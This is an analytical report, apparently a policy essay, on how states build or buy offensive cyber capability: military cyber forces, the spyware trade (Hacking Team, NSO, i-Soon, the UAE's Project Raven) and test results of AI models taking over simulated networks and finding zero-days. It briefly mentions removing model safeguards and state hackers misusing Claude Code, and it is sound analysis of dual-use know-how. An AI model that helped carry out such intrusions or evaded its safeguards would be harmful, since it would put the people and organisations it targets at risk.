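Britain has tried to solve this problem by bringing soldiers and spies together in the National Cyber Force. Skingsley reports that the force may interfere with a terrorist's phone, help prevent online fraud and child sexual abuse, or protect military aircraft from attack. Its staff can therefore work on real targets every day, which Smeets thinks helps them improve and gives them a reason not to leave for the private sector. He regards close ties with an intelligence service as one of the best signs that a military cyber force is serious, along with a peacetime mandate and an expensive cyber range.

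The United States did something similar by giving one officer command of both US Cyber Command and the NSA. According to Blessing, this let the new command use the NSA's people and technology, whereas Estonia's military had no such agency to draw on.

Smeets warns that combining the two can increase the risk of exposing spying operations. It may also frighten other states, which could respond by breaking into more networks to look for early signs of an attack. Sepich doubts that a larger state would have much reason to worry if a small country with no record of attacks merged its units. Sepich is probably right about most newcomers, so the prospect of better-trained staff seems to outweigh the risk of alarming a stronger rival. Small countries may find it harder to spare good people from spying.

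The American experience also suggests that states can be held back by a lack of permission as well as a lack of skill. In 2015, US policy was still to take the least action necessary against threats. By 2018 the policy was to "defend forward," meaning US Cyber Command would routinely operate outside its own networks to stop attacks near their source. That November, it disrupted internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda organization, on the day of the US midterm elections. The command's head later said it had run more than two dozen operations to protect the 2020 election.

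The speed of this response suggests that US Cyber Command already had the skill and had been waiting for permission. Cutting off one organization's internet access is much easier than sabotaging a power grid, but it did require acting against a chosen target on a chosen day. The command also had advantages a Dutch or Estonian force would lack. It had gained experience against the Islamic State in 2016, according to *Ten Years In* (Schneider, Goldman and Warner, 2020), a collection of essays by scholars and officers. By 2020 its 133 teams had also matured. A force without that background would probably have taken years to use the same freedom.

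### Talent, law or will

Iran and North Korea met few of these requirements and could not have matched American spending on people or training, but both carried out cyberattacks. Iran opened its cyber command in 2010, and within about two years hackers linked to its government had wiped computers at Saudi Aramco. Schneider and colleagues also list Iran's flooding of New York's financial networks with traffic in 2012 and 2013. In 2014, Iran deleted data at the parent company of an American casino, and North Korea attacked Sony Pictures.

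Smeets explains this by sorting states according to their resources and the limits on their operations. The examples come from Pijpers's review.

| | Few limits on operations | Many limits on operations |
|---|---|---|
| **Many resources** | "Loose cannon": Russia | "Gentle giant": the United States until 2018 |
| **Few resources** | "Troublemaker": North Korea | "Paper tiger": the Netherlands |

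A state with few scruples can attack whatever its existing tools work on. One that accepts more limits usually has to start with a particular target, study it, build tools for it and avoid harming anyone else. So a poor state that accepts few limits can cause damage sooner than a richer one whose lawyers and ministers insist on precision.

The typology's claim that states with many limits cannot achieve strategic effects at all goes too far. The United States counts as a gentle giant until 2018, yet Stuxnet, the best-known sabotage operation of the period, is usually attributed to it. Requiring presidential approval evidently could allow a rare and ambitious operation, but it was less suited to the frequent, smaller ones from which a large military force could learn.

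The table describes where states stand at one moment, but limits on operations also affect resources over time. A state that lets its hackers attack often tends to develop better hackers, while one that forbids practice will lose good people even if it starts with plenty of them. Russia's advantage over many NATO forces may come as much from practice as from money. A paper tiger that changed its laws would not immediately become a loose cannon.

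Fear of the consequences can also hold back a state with both skill and money. The United States decided against cyberattacks on Libya in 2011 for fear of setting a precedent, and it was reluctant to retaliate against Iran for denial-of-service attacks on American banks. In 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, the United States chose a cyberattack over airstrikes. The law did not forbid any of these attacks outright, so the decisions probably differed because of what leaders thought they would gain or risk.

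According to American University, Smeets finds that only seven states have carried out effect operations: the United States, Russia, China, Israel, North Korea, Iran and the United Kingdom. The list is probably too short. Five of the seven already had a cyber force in 2000, which could mean that capability takes a long time to build, or that states with serious enemies tend to start early and are more willing to attack.

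Greece and Thailand also had cyber forces in 2000, a decade before Iran opened its command, but neither is on Smeets's list, so an early start was not enough. They may have had less reason to attack, tighter limits or weaker hackers than Iran. The public record does not show which mattered most.

The barrier seems to depend on the kind of attack. A government that wants to wipe a poorly defended company's computers, and does not care much which company, needs only a small group of competent hackers and the will to use them. Many states could probably find such a group, so law or choice more likely explains their inactivity. Disabling a particular power station at the start of a war requires a team that has practiced for years and, ideally, is already inside the network. For that kind of attack, talent is the main barrier for most states, and a peacetime mandate would remove it only slowly.

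## Records of states buying intrusion tools and expertise

A government short of skilled hackers can try to buy tools and expertise. About 100 governments have bought hacking software from private companies, mostly to read people's phones and email. Leaked emails, contracts and court records show in fair detail how much of a working cyber force they got for their money.

### What is for sale

*Countering cyber proliferation*, a 2021 report by DeSombre, Shires and colleagues for the Atlantic Council think tank, calls this business "access as a service." A company sells a government a way into someone's phone, computer or account, along with the help it needs to use it.

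*Countering Cyber Proliferation* divides what companies sell into five "pillars": exploits and the flaws behind them, malware that runs on the victim's device after the break-in, servers and software for controlling that malware, management of operations, and training and support. These closely match PETIO, Smeets's list of what a cyber force needs. In principle, a state can therefore buy every part of a cyber force, although it must still find capable people to train.

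NSO Group, founded in 2010 by former members of Israeli intelligence, offers most of this in one package. Its product, Pegasus, extracts data from a phone without the owner's knowledge. NSO demonstrates the software, trains the customer's operators and sends engineers to fix problems on site. It says customers choose the targets and that it conducts no operations itself. DeSombre and colleagues doubt that NSO is so separate from its customers' operations, because it provides infrastructure for them and support while they are in progress.

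Intrusion tools are cheap by military standards. Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, charged an upfront license fee of €40,000 for breaking into Windows devices, according to Defense One's *Someone Just Leaked The Price List for Cyberwar* (2015). Motherboard found from contracts and invoices that Sudan's intelligence service made two payments of €480,000 for the company's system, roughly a million dollars in total. Many European governments spend more than that on a cyber range alone.

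The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia reportedly paid tens of millions of dollars in installments for NSO's Pegasus spyware. NSO reportedly had 60 customers in 2019 and revenue of about $250 million the year before, or around $4 million per customer. The Chinese contractor i-Soon charged the equivalent of $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, according to the US Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* of its employees, and extra to analyze the contents.

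Private companies also account for a good share of known zero-days. DeSombre and colleagues examined 129 that Google had listed as used in real attacks since 2014. Researchers had publicly attributed 72 of them, including 14 to private companies, more than to any single state. This share may be inflated, because investigators have more chances to find an exploit that a company sells to many customers.

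### How many states have bought

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, estimated in 2023 that more than 80 countries had bought spyware over the previous decade, according to The Record's *More than 80 countries have purchased spyware, British cyber agency warns*. The estimate combined classified intelligence with academic work, open sources and industry information, so outsiders cannot fully check it. SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End* (2026) reported that the NCSC raised the figure to around 100 in April 2026.

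The best count from public evidence is somewhat lower. Feldstein and Kot (2023), in *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?*, found that at least 74 governments had bought spyware or digital forensics technology between 2011 and 2023. Their inventory for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, had listed 65 in December 2020. Part of the increase comes from expanding the inventory beyond spyware to include forensic equipment that copies data from phones the police have already seized. That equipment is invasive, but it does not let a government hack anyone remotely.

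Izycki's count of 85 buyer states is close to the first British estimate. The Atlantic Council also reports at least 80, but it cites The Record's article, so its figure is not independent evidence.

The two British figures work out to nearly seven new buyers a year, compared with four or five new cyber forces a year in Blessing's data. The comparison is rough because the British figures appear to be running totals, in which a country that bought spyware once in 2014 still counts, and because the NCSC may have become better at finding buyers. But the number of buyers is well above both the 61 states that had a cyber force in 2018 and the 34 that the Council on Foreign Relations suspects of sponsoring operations, so buying spyware seems to be the most common way for a state to acquire any offensive cyber capability.

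The buyers include many democracies. Feldstein and Kot classify 44 of the 74 governments in their data as autocracies and 30 as democracies, and at least 14 members of the European Union have acquired Pegasus. Supply is much more concentrated than demand, since 56 of the 74 governments bought from companies based in Israel or connected to it.

### Hacking Team's customers

In July 2015, someone published 400 gigabytes of Hacking Team's emails, invoices and source code. The company's Remote Control System could infect a phone or computer, steal files, read email, take photographs and record conversations. The Intercept (2015) found government customers in Ethiopia, Bahrain, Egypt, Kazakhstan, Morocco, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Sudan, Azerbaijan and Turkey. At its peak that year, the company had customers in 41 countries.

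The leak also allowed a rare check on forensic work by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, which had already identified some of the customer countries by tracing the spyware. The leaked emails confirmed all of those countries and revealed several more. Forensic counts are therefore more likely to miss buyers than to include countries that bought nothing.

Customers got a finished toolset, but some had trouble using it. The Intercept describes Hacking Team managers as exasperated by some clients' poor technical skills. According to emails quoted by Defense One, one client could not install the system because it lacked permission to run an internet line to its office.

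Customers also depended on the company after the sale. Each customer's spyware sent stolen data through a proxy server to hide the data's destination. Vice reported that under the company's crisis procedure, staff could use a hidden watermark to match a leaked copy of the spyware to a customer, then disable that customer's proxy. A government with its own developers and servers would not have faced this risk.

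Hacking Team struggled to get good exploits. Tsyrklevich (2015), in *Hacking Team*, used the leaked emails to study its purchases and found that many sellers would deal only with governments, so the company had to rely mainly on small, little-known suppliers. Its early purchases from two exploit companies, D2Sec and VUPEN, did not include the high-quality exploits it wanted, according to a passage from the study quoted in Schneier's *Hacking Team's Purchasing of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*. Some of its government customers could perhaps have bought better exploits directly, but they would then have needed people who could turn them into working operations.

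### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE tried to gain expertise by hiring people who had it. In 2008, the former US counterterrorism coordinator Richard Clarke helped it create its first cyber surveillance agency. A year or two later, the UAE hired CyberPoint, a Baltimore contractor. According to *Prosecuting Project Raven* (Van Grack and Folio, 2021), which draws on Reuters reporting, CyberPoint brought in more than a dozen former US intelligence operatives for what became known as Project Raven.

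CyberPoint had a US export license for the work, on condition that it did not target Americans. The UAE government supplied a list of targets. The American staff looked for weaknesses, built or bought the malware and helped with monitoring, while Emirati operatives carried out the break-ins. The first targets were members of the Islamic State, but the list grew to include foreign governments, reporters and human rights activists.

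In late 2015 and early 2016, the government moved the contract from CyberPoint to DarkMatter, an Emirati company. DarkMatter did not have enough hacking expertise to do the work, according to the US Department of State's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2023) to Marc Baier, a former CyberPoint manager. So it offered Baier and other American managers more money to change employers. They kept working in the same building, with the same terminals and infrastructure.

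The new team arranged for DarkMatter to buy exploits from two American companies and built systems that could break into a phone without the owner clicking on anything. The team collected data from thousands of targets around the world. These details are fairly reliable because Baier admitted the underlying facts under oath in a separate agreement with the Justice Department.

The UAE is the best example of a state buying nearly everything a cyber force needs, but the process was slow. About seven years passed between Clarke's work and the move to DarkMatter, and the new company still needed the American managers. The Emiratis may have learned more than this suggests, because DarkMatter was a different organization from the agency it served. Some of its Emirati staff could evidently work alone later, when they ran operations against Americans without telling their American colleagues.

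The program also seems to have continued after 2019, when the charged conduct of the Americans in the court case ended. The group that Recorded Future linked to the UAE was using a zero-day in 2025. It is unclear who does this work now. The UAE may have trained its own experts, hired other foreigners or bought the exploit.

### i-Soon and China's security bureaus

i-Soon's customers belonged to a state that already had some of the world's most active hackers. Someone leaked the company's internal documents in early 2024, and US prosecutors unsealed charges about a year later, as SecurityWeek's *US Indicts China’s iSoon ‘Hackers-for-Hire’ Operatives* reported. According to the indictment, the company worked with at least 43 bureaus of China's Ministry of State Security and Ministry of Public Security, in at least 31 provinces and municipalities. It had more than 100 employees at times, and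 its revenue in 2021 was in the tens of millions of dollars.

Some bureaus gave i-Soon a target and paid for the stolen data. In other cases, its hackers broke in on their own initiative and looked for a buyer afterward, as Fortune (2025) also reported. They got into about 200 email accounts at a large American religious organization and offered both ministries access to them. At i-Soon's usual prices, all 200 would have cost between $2 million and $15 million.

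The company also sold hacking software to police and trained officers to use it without the company's help. One program collected passwords through deceptive emails and copies of websites, and others targeted Outlook, Gmail, Twitter and Android phones. In 2018, the Ministry of Public Security used the Gmail program to get into a New York newspaper employee's account.

i-Soon had more trouble with better-protected targets. In October 2017, its employees sent deceptive emails to more than 100 accounts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, without success. In May 2018, a former i-Soon hacker targeted about 63 accounts at the US Department of Commerce and one of its agencies. That attack failed partly because the agency required a second form of identification besides a password. Two failures are limited evidence, but they suggest that a bureau could buy access to a newspaper's email more easily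 than to a military intelligence agency's.

Every count of states with cyber capability includes China as one state, so these counts miss the spread of capability to its provincial police bureaus. A bureau that buys a program and a training course gains a new ability, even though China as a whole gains little. The bureaus could presumably also ask the central government for help with a difficult target, an option Sudan did not have.

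The table compares what each group of buyers got.

| PETIO element | Hacking Team's customers | UAE | Chinese security bureaus |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Support from the seller, but some local staff struggled | American experts and Emirati operatives | The contractor's hackers, and training for police |
| Exploits | Whatever the seller could find | Bought from American companies and others, or developed by the team | Included in the contractor's services |
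| Toolset | A finished spyware system | Built or bought by the team | Programs for email, social media and phones |
| Infrastructure | Proxies the seller could disable | Servers the team set up under false identities | Supplied by the contractor for its own hacks |
| Organizational structure | Had to provide their own | American managers inside an Emirati company | Used existing police and intelligence bureaus |
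| Main thing lacking | Skilled staff and independence from the seller | Enough local experts, at least in 2016 | A reliable way into well-defended agencies |

### Surveillance and sabotage

For phone surveillance, buying tools let many governments skip the years of work needed to build a cyber force. Digital Watch's *UK NCSC warns about the proliferation of commercial cyber tools and services* reports that the NCSC's 2023 assessment concluded that commercial tools give buyers abilities they could not develop themselves, some of which rival those of state-linked hacking groups. Izycki's evidence of states relying on private vendors also supports this.

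No buyer in the three cases is known to have damaged or shut down industrial equipment. The closest act in the i-Soon indictment is a December 2016 attack in which the company, at a police officer's direction, flooded a New York newspaper's website with traffic and took it offline for a time.

Russian contractors have gone further by developing tools that disrupt services. DeSombre and colleagues describe FRONTON, malware that two companies developed so that Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) could use other people's internet-connected devices to flood targets with traffic. Another contractor, given the pseudonym ENFER, reportedly developed ways to intercept and block telephone service. ENFER's work is the closest of these examples to an attack on infrastructure, though the account of it rests partly on confidential discussions with sources. ENFER's government customers also already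 had many hackers, so the case is weak evidence that a state can buy capability instead of developing its own hackers.

DeSombre and colleagues also write that the market has contributed to compromises of critical national infrastructure. A compromise may only mean a break-in, and none of their three case studies includes a customer using a purchased tool to damage a plant. The same caution applies to British warnings in 2026. UNN's *Britain believes 100 countries have cyberattack technologies* describes tools that can be used to hack into critical infrastructure, but after breaking into Ukrainian energy companies, Sandworm needed well over a year before it first cut the power.

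The economics of the business probably explain much of the gap. Millions of people use the same model of phone, so a company can develop one exploit and sell it to dozens of governments. A tool for sabotaging a particular power station might have only one customer, and the seller would have to learn how that station works. In addition, most known buyers are police forces and intelligence agencies, which want information. Chatham House (2024) notes that hacking is a very attractive way to collect it because phones and cloud storage hold so much personal data.

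Secret sales of sabotage tools are unlikely to be common after more than a decade of leaks, lawsuits and investigations, but they are still possible. Much of what outsiders know comes from leaks at surveillance companies and from victims who had their phones examined. A company that sold sabotage tools would probably be more careful, and its customer might keep the tool unused until a war.

Purchased spyware could help with sabotage indirectly. An engineer's phone may contain passwords, diagrams and messages about how a plant runs, and gathering that kind of intelligence is what made Stuxnet so expensive. A state could also hire foreigners, as the UAE did, but recruit engineers who know industrial control systems. That seems a more promising way to acquire the ability to sabotage than buying software alone.

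### Controls on sellers

Export controls are weakest on expertise, the part of the trade that matters most to a new cyber force. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which a group of states coordinate their controls on sensitive exports, added "intrusion software" to its control list in 2013. By 2021, after objections from researchers and industry, that entry covered only the technology for controlling malware. It never covered training or the management of operations. UAE officials said in interviews that DarkMatter was partly a way around the arrangement, since a local company could hire foreign experts instead of importing their products.

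The United States has tried to control the experts through its own laws. In September 2021, Baier and his colleagues Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke agreed to pay fines and accept limits on their future work, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if the men complied. The State Department later barred Baier from the arms trade for three years. Van Grack and Folio expected tougher treatment in future cases. The threat of penalties may discourage other former spies from taking such jobs, but the penalties in this case came too late to affect the UAE program the three men had helped build.

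European licensing records are better evidence of an effect. Feldstein and Kot report that EU members approved at least 317 exports of surveillance technology between 2015 and 2017 and rejected 14, or about 4 percent. In 2019, they granted 44 licenses for cyber surveillance items and refused 81, or 65 percent. The two sets of figures may not cover exactly the same goods, but the increase in the refusal rate is large.

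Sellers often respond to tighter export rules by moving. According to a member of the European Parliament who investigated the trade, several companies moved their export departments to Europe, particularly Cyprus, each time Israel tightened its rules. Bangladesh was not on Israel's list of approved customers, but its telecommunications monitoring agency bought interception equipment from an Israeli businessman's company through a subsidiary in Cyprus.

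Action against individual companies has hurt them badly but has done less damage to the market. FinFisher, a German company, closed in 2022 after police raids. The United States put NSO on a trade blacklist in 2021, which drove it close to bankruptcy. Hacking Team changed its name after the leak and has found few new customers. But governments turned to newer sellers such as Cytrox, and some had never depended on a single supplier. Egyptian operators had Pegasus and Cytrox's Predator on the same opposition politician's phone at the same time.

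Even complete success against the large spyware companies would not end the surveillance, because free spyware is available. A hacking group in Pakistan downloaded some from the code-sharing site GitHub and changed it slightly. Feldstein and Kot argue that it would still help if governments such as Egypt's had to use less advanced spyware.

The Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France began in 2024, asks governments and companies to follow principles that the NCSC describes as accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. There is no clear evidence so far that it has reduced sales. The British estimate of the number of buyers rose from 80 in 2023 to 100 in 2026, but this does not show that the process failed, because a running total would have risen even if the process had slowed new purchases.

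Direct refusals by a seller's government have had the clearest effect on what particular buyers could do. Israel blocked Ukraine from buying Pegasus and stopped Estonia from using it against Russian targets, reportedly to avoid a confrontation with Russia. Both countries could pay for Pegasus, and Estonia had its own cyber command, but neither could use it against Russia, the adversary that worried them most.

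## Tests of AI systems on hacking tasks

A government that cannot train, hire or buy enough hackers may be able to use an AI model instead. In controlled tests in 2026, the best models took over simulated company networks without human help and found previously unknown flaws in real software. There is much less evidence that a model could evade a watchful security team or sabotage a specific power station.

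### Simulated company networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Its simplest tests are self-contained tasks, such as breaking into a small system to retrieve a hidden code. Testers rate each task by how long a human expert would need, then estimate the longest task a model completes 80 percent of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put this at 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the American company Anthropic released in September 2025. By May 2026, a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks rated at eight hours or more.

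In February 2026 the institute had estimated that the length of tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take almost two years. The comparison exaggerates the speedup somewhat, since Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model of its time. There are also few long tasks, and the institute has timed few experts on them. But this set of tasks, the longest of which should take an expert 12 hours, is clearly no longer hard enough to measure what the newest models can do.

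Cyber ranges are harder because the model must link many steps together and recover from its mistakes. AISI's range called The Last Ones imitates a company network of about 20 computers. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours. The attacker starts with access to the network, and the designers planted a route for it to find. A second range, Cooling Tower, involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The third, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route.

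| Range | Model | Results published | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | None (average of 16 steps out of 32) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 (average of 22 steps) |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
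| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

A model's score depends partly on how much computing the testers allow. They usually limit each attempt on The Last Ones to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model was still making progress as it approached that limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

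Like many real companies, The Last Ones is badly defended. Only 32 percent of British businesses have a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, according to a government survey cited in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025). Murphy and Stone argue that a shortage of skilled attackers has limited the number of attacks, since there are plenty of vulnerable companies. If they are right, an attacker who does not need to hit a particular target could still do a lot of harm with a model that can beat only weak networks.

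### A better-defended network

Zero Energy is a test range that imitates the office network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and expected it to stay difficult for some time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

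The attacks were also cheap. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. For comparison, i-Soon charged at least $10,000 per email inbox, though that price included profit and its targets were real.

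GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which suggests with 95 percent confidence that it would beat this network at least 78 percent of the time. But every run attacked the same network, so they don't show how the model would do against other well-secured companies. AISI has not yet tested models from other developers, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, on Zero Energy.

A setup mistake also made the test easier. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the models began with more access to internal systems than the designers intended, although they had no passwords. As a result, neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy has yet shown whether a model can break into a company from outside. The next version of Zero Energy will have separate tests for models that start outside the network and models that start inside it.

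### Flaws in real software

A simulated network contains only what its designers put there. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, has instead built a set of challenges called FrontierCyber from current commercial software and hardware. The model gets an objective, such as running code on a device, and nobody has planted a flaw for it to find. The target systems keep the defenses they would have in normal use, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

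GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the 226 challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 86, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system that would let an attacker with network access to the server run commands on it. It found another in a common browser, but the testers had switched off a protective layer that an attacker would normally also have to defeat.

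Astra solved 63 percent of the challenges that Irregular rated easy, 30 percent of the medium ones, 39 percent of the hard ones and none in the top category, Elite. Since it did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, the ratings are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. Its failure on every Elite challenge is more informative, and Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets.

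Finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it are separate skills, and there is better evidence of recent progress in writing exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

Progress in finding flaws is harder to measure. Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software. In May 2026, the number of serious flaws reported by 21 notable organizations was 262 percent above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, so the increase may come largely from more searching. In curl, a heavily checked piece of free software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four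 false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI systems were already good at finding flaws.

Cheaper exploits would help governments like those that once relied on Hacking Team. Human researchers have typically needed about three weeks to turn a flaw into a working exploit, according to a 2017 estimate cited by Murphy and Stone. Software makers can use the same AI models to find and fix flaws first, so who gains the advantage will depend partly on how quickly owners install the fixes.

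### Defenders, detection and physical equipment

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. The Last Ones had neither, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. The lack of a penalty makes repeated attempts look more useful than they would be against a real company.

The first version of Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts on The Last Ones. If attempts are independent and failures have no consequences, a model with that success rate has about a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If half of all failures alert a security team that then shuts the attacker out permanently, the chance falls to about 46 percent. The detection rate is invented, but the example shows how much a score could depend on whether the test includes a defender. An attacker who did not care which company it broke into could move on to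 another one after being shut out.

Avoiding detection is also the skill in which Irregular found no progress. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 52 percent of evasion attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol on 51 percent, while Astra scored 100 percent on both attacking networks and exploiting flaws. The tests included only 22 challenges across all three skills. Still, the lack of improvement is a reason to doubt that the Zero Energy results would carry over to a company with an alert security team.

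Newer tests have begun to include an active defender. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), one AI agent attacked simulated networks of about 20 and 30 computers while another defended them using monitoring software. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.6, a weaker model than either version of Astra. The networks' weaknesses included default and reused passwords. Zero Energy had stronger security but no active defender. None of these tests combines a well-secured network, experienced human defenders and one of the newest models.

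Tests of attacks on industrial equipment are at an earlier stage. The first version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the attempt showed little about its industrial skills. The later version succeeded three times, which shows that a model can get through both the office and industrial parts of the range but is weaker evidence that it could damage a real plant. A solvable range has to contain everything the attacker needs, and the computers at Natanz may not have.

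### People working with AI

There is less evidence on *uplift*, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without one. A good test would give an AI model to a random half of a group of novices, have everyone attack the same network, and compare the results.

Two studies from February 2026 come closest to measuring uplift, but neither does so directly. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) recorded how 41 participants in a university-level hacking competition used AI to solve new challenges, and also tested AI agents alone on the same challenges. The results allow a comparison of AI with and without human help, but they don't show how the participants would have done without AI.

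In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner (2026) examined how a novice learned to solve hacking challenges with an AI agent. The agent gave an overview of the task and some structure, which made it easier to begin, but it also raised problems of trust and dependence. A case study of one novice cannot show how large the benefit is or how often others would get it, but it suggests that a cyber force could train beginners faster with AI and end up with operators who struggle when the AI is wrong.

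The lack of uplift studies matters less for some tasks than it did a year ago. GPT-6.2 Astra needed only a general goal to take over Zero Energy, so a novice who could set it up the same way would presumably get a similar result. But novices would not have AISI's staff to prepare the software, and the testers had switched off the safeguards that normally make the model refuse such work. In a real attack, someone also has to choose the target and recognize when the model has misunderstood it.

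### How far open-weight models lag

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed, meaning customers use them through the companies' own systems. The companies can then watch for misuse, ban users and train the models to refuse harmful requests. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI offers a more permissive version of Astra only to approved security users.

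These restrictions hold back the spread of a capability only until someone releases an open-weight model with similar abilities. Anyone can download such a model and run it where its developer can't monitor its use, and removing its safeguards is often easy. The developer also can't withdraw the model once people have copies.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for models released during most of 2025. The paper measured the gap by finding the earlier closed model that each open model matched. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, performed about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, but on cyber ranges it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025.

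Open-weight models are also cheaper to use. A full attempt on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it was not good value for a serious attacker.

Tests of Kimi K3 show that the delay depends on the skill. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model in July 2026, with the weights due later that month. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together, and CAISI (2026) published the results. Kimi K3 took over The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, less than four months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. On average it reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

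Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits. In a test on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs website code, the best American models wrote exploits that gave full control over code execution for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 wrote none. The open-weight models had not caught up in this skill by July, so the length of the delay is not yet known.

If the delay of four to seven months still holds, an open-weight model will match GPT-6.2 Astra between mid-March and mid-June 2027. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that closed models made in April, and Kimi K3's failure with exploits is a reason to expect a longer wait. But the earlier GPT-6 Astra also beat Zero Energy, so an open-weight model that can do the same could arrive sooner. An attacker who stole a closed model or found a reliable way around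 its safeguards would not have to wait.

### Which parts of a cyber force AI can supply

The table compares the test results with Smeets's PETIO list.

| PETIO element | What the tests show | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People | Models can do much of the work of analysts, developers and operators | Strong for technical work on simulated networks, weak for other roles |
| Exploits | Models find zero-days and write working exploits for real software | Strong, except against fully hardened targets |
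| Toolset | Both Astra models built their own tools during an attack | Fairly strong |
| Infrastructure | The models worked inside networks that the testers provided | Very weak |
| Organizational structure | The testers chose the target and decided when to begin | None |

The ranges may matter more to new cyber forces than the exploit tests, if Rob Joyce is right that a persistent attacker doesn't need zero-days. Persistence used to require skilled people who could work on one victim for months. GPT-6.2 Astra worked alone for a median of more than 15 hours on Zero Energy, and a government can run many copies of a model at once. A real campaign lasts much longer, and the victim's network changes during it.

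Internet access was off throughout the Zero Energy test, so the models never had to rent servers, hide who was paying for them or replace them after they were discovered. This infrastructure is a smaller obstacle because a government can already buy much of it, as Hacking Team's customers did. Something like GCHQ's database of network engineers would be harder to replace.

Knowledge of a particular target is probably the largest gap. Before the 2015 blackout, Sandworm spent five months getting into the control systems and fourteen more learning to use them. Results from the ranges suggest that AI could shorten the first period considerably. It might also shorten the second if a company keeps good manuals and diagrams on its network, since models can read these much faster than people. If only the engineers have this knowledge, the attacker would still need spies or a former employee.

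An attack on physical equipment also needs testing, as Stuxnet did. An AI model could probably write a simulation of a plant quickly, but someone would need measurements from the real equipment to check it. None of the AI tests measured whether a model could predict what a command would do to a machine it had never seen, or limit the damage to the intended target.

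## Reports of states using AI in real operations

Hackers linked to China and Russia have used commercial AI models to break into foreign governments and companies. Both countries had skilled hackers long before these models existed, so in these cases AI strengthened established powers. None of the main public cases clearly shows AI giving a state its first real hacking capability, though such a case would be hard to recognize.

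### China's use of Claude in 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organizations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group ran the campaign.

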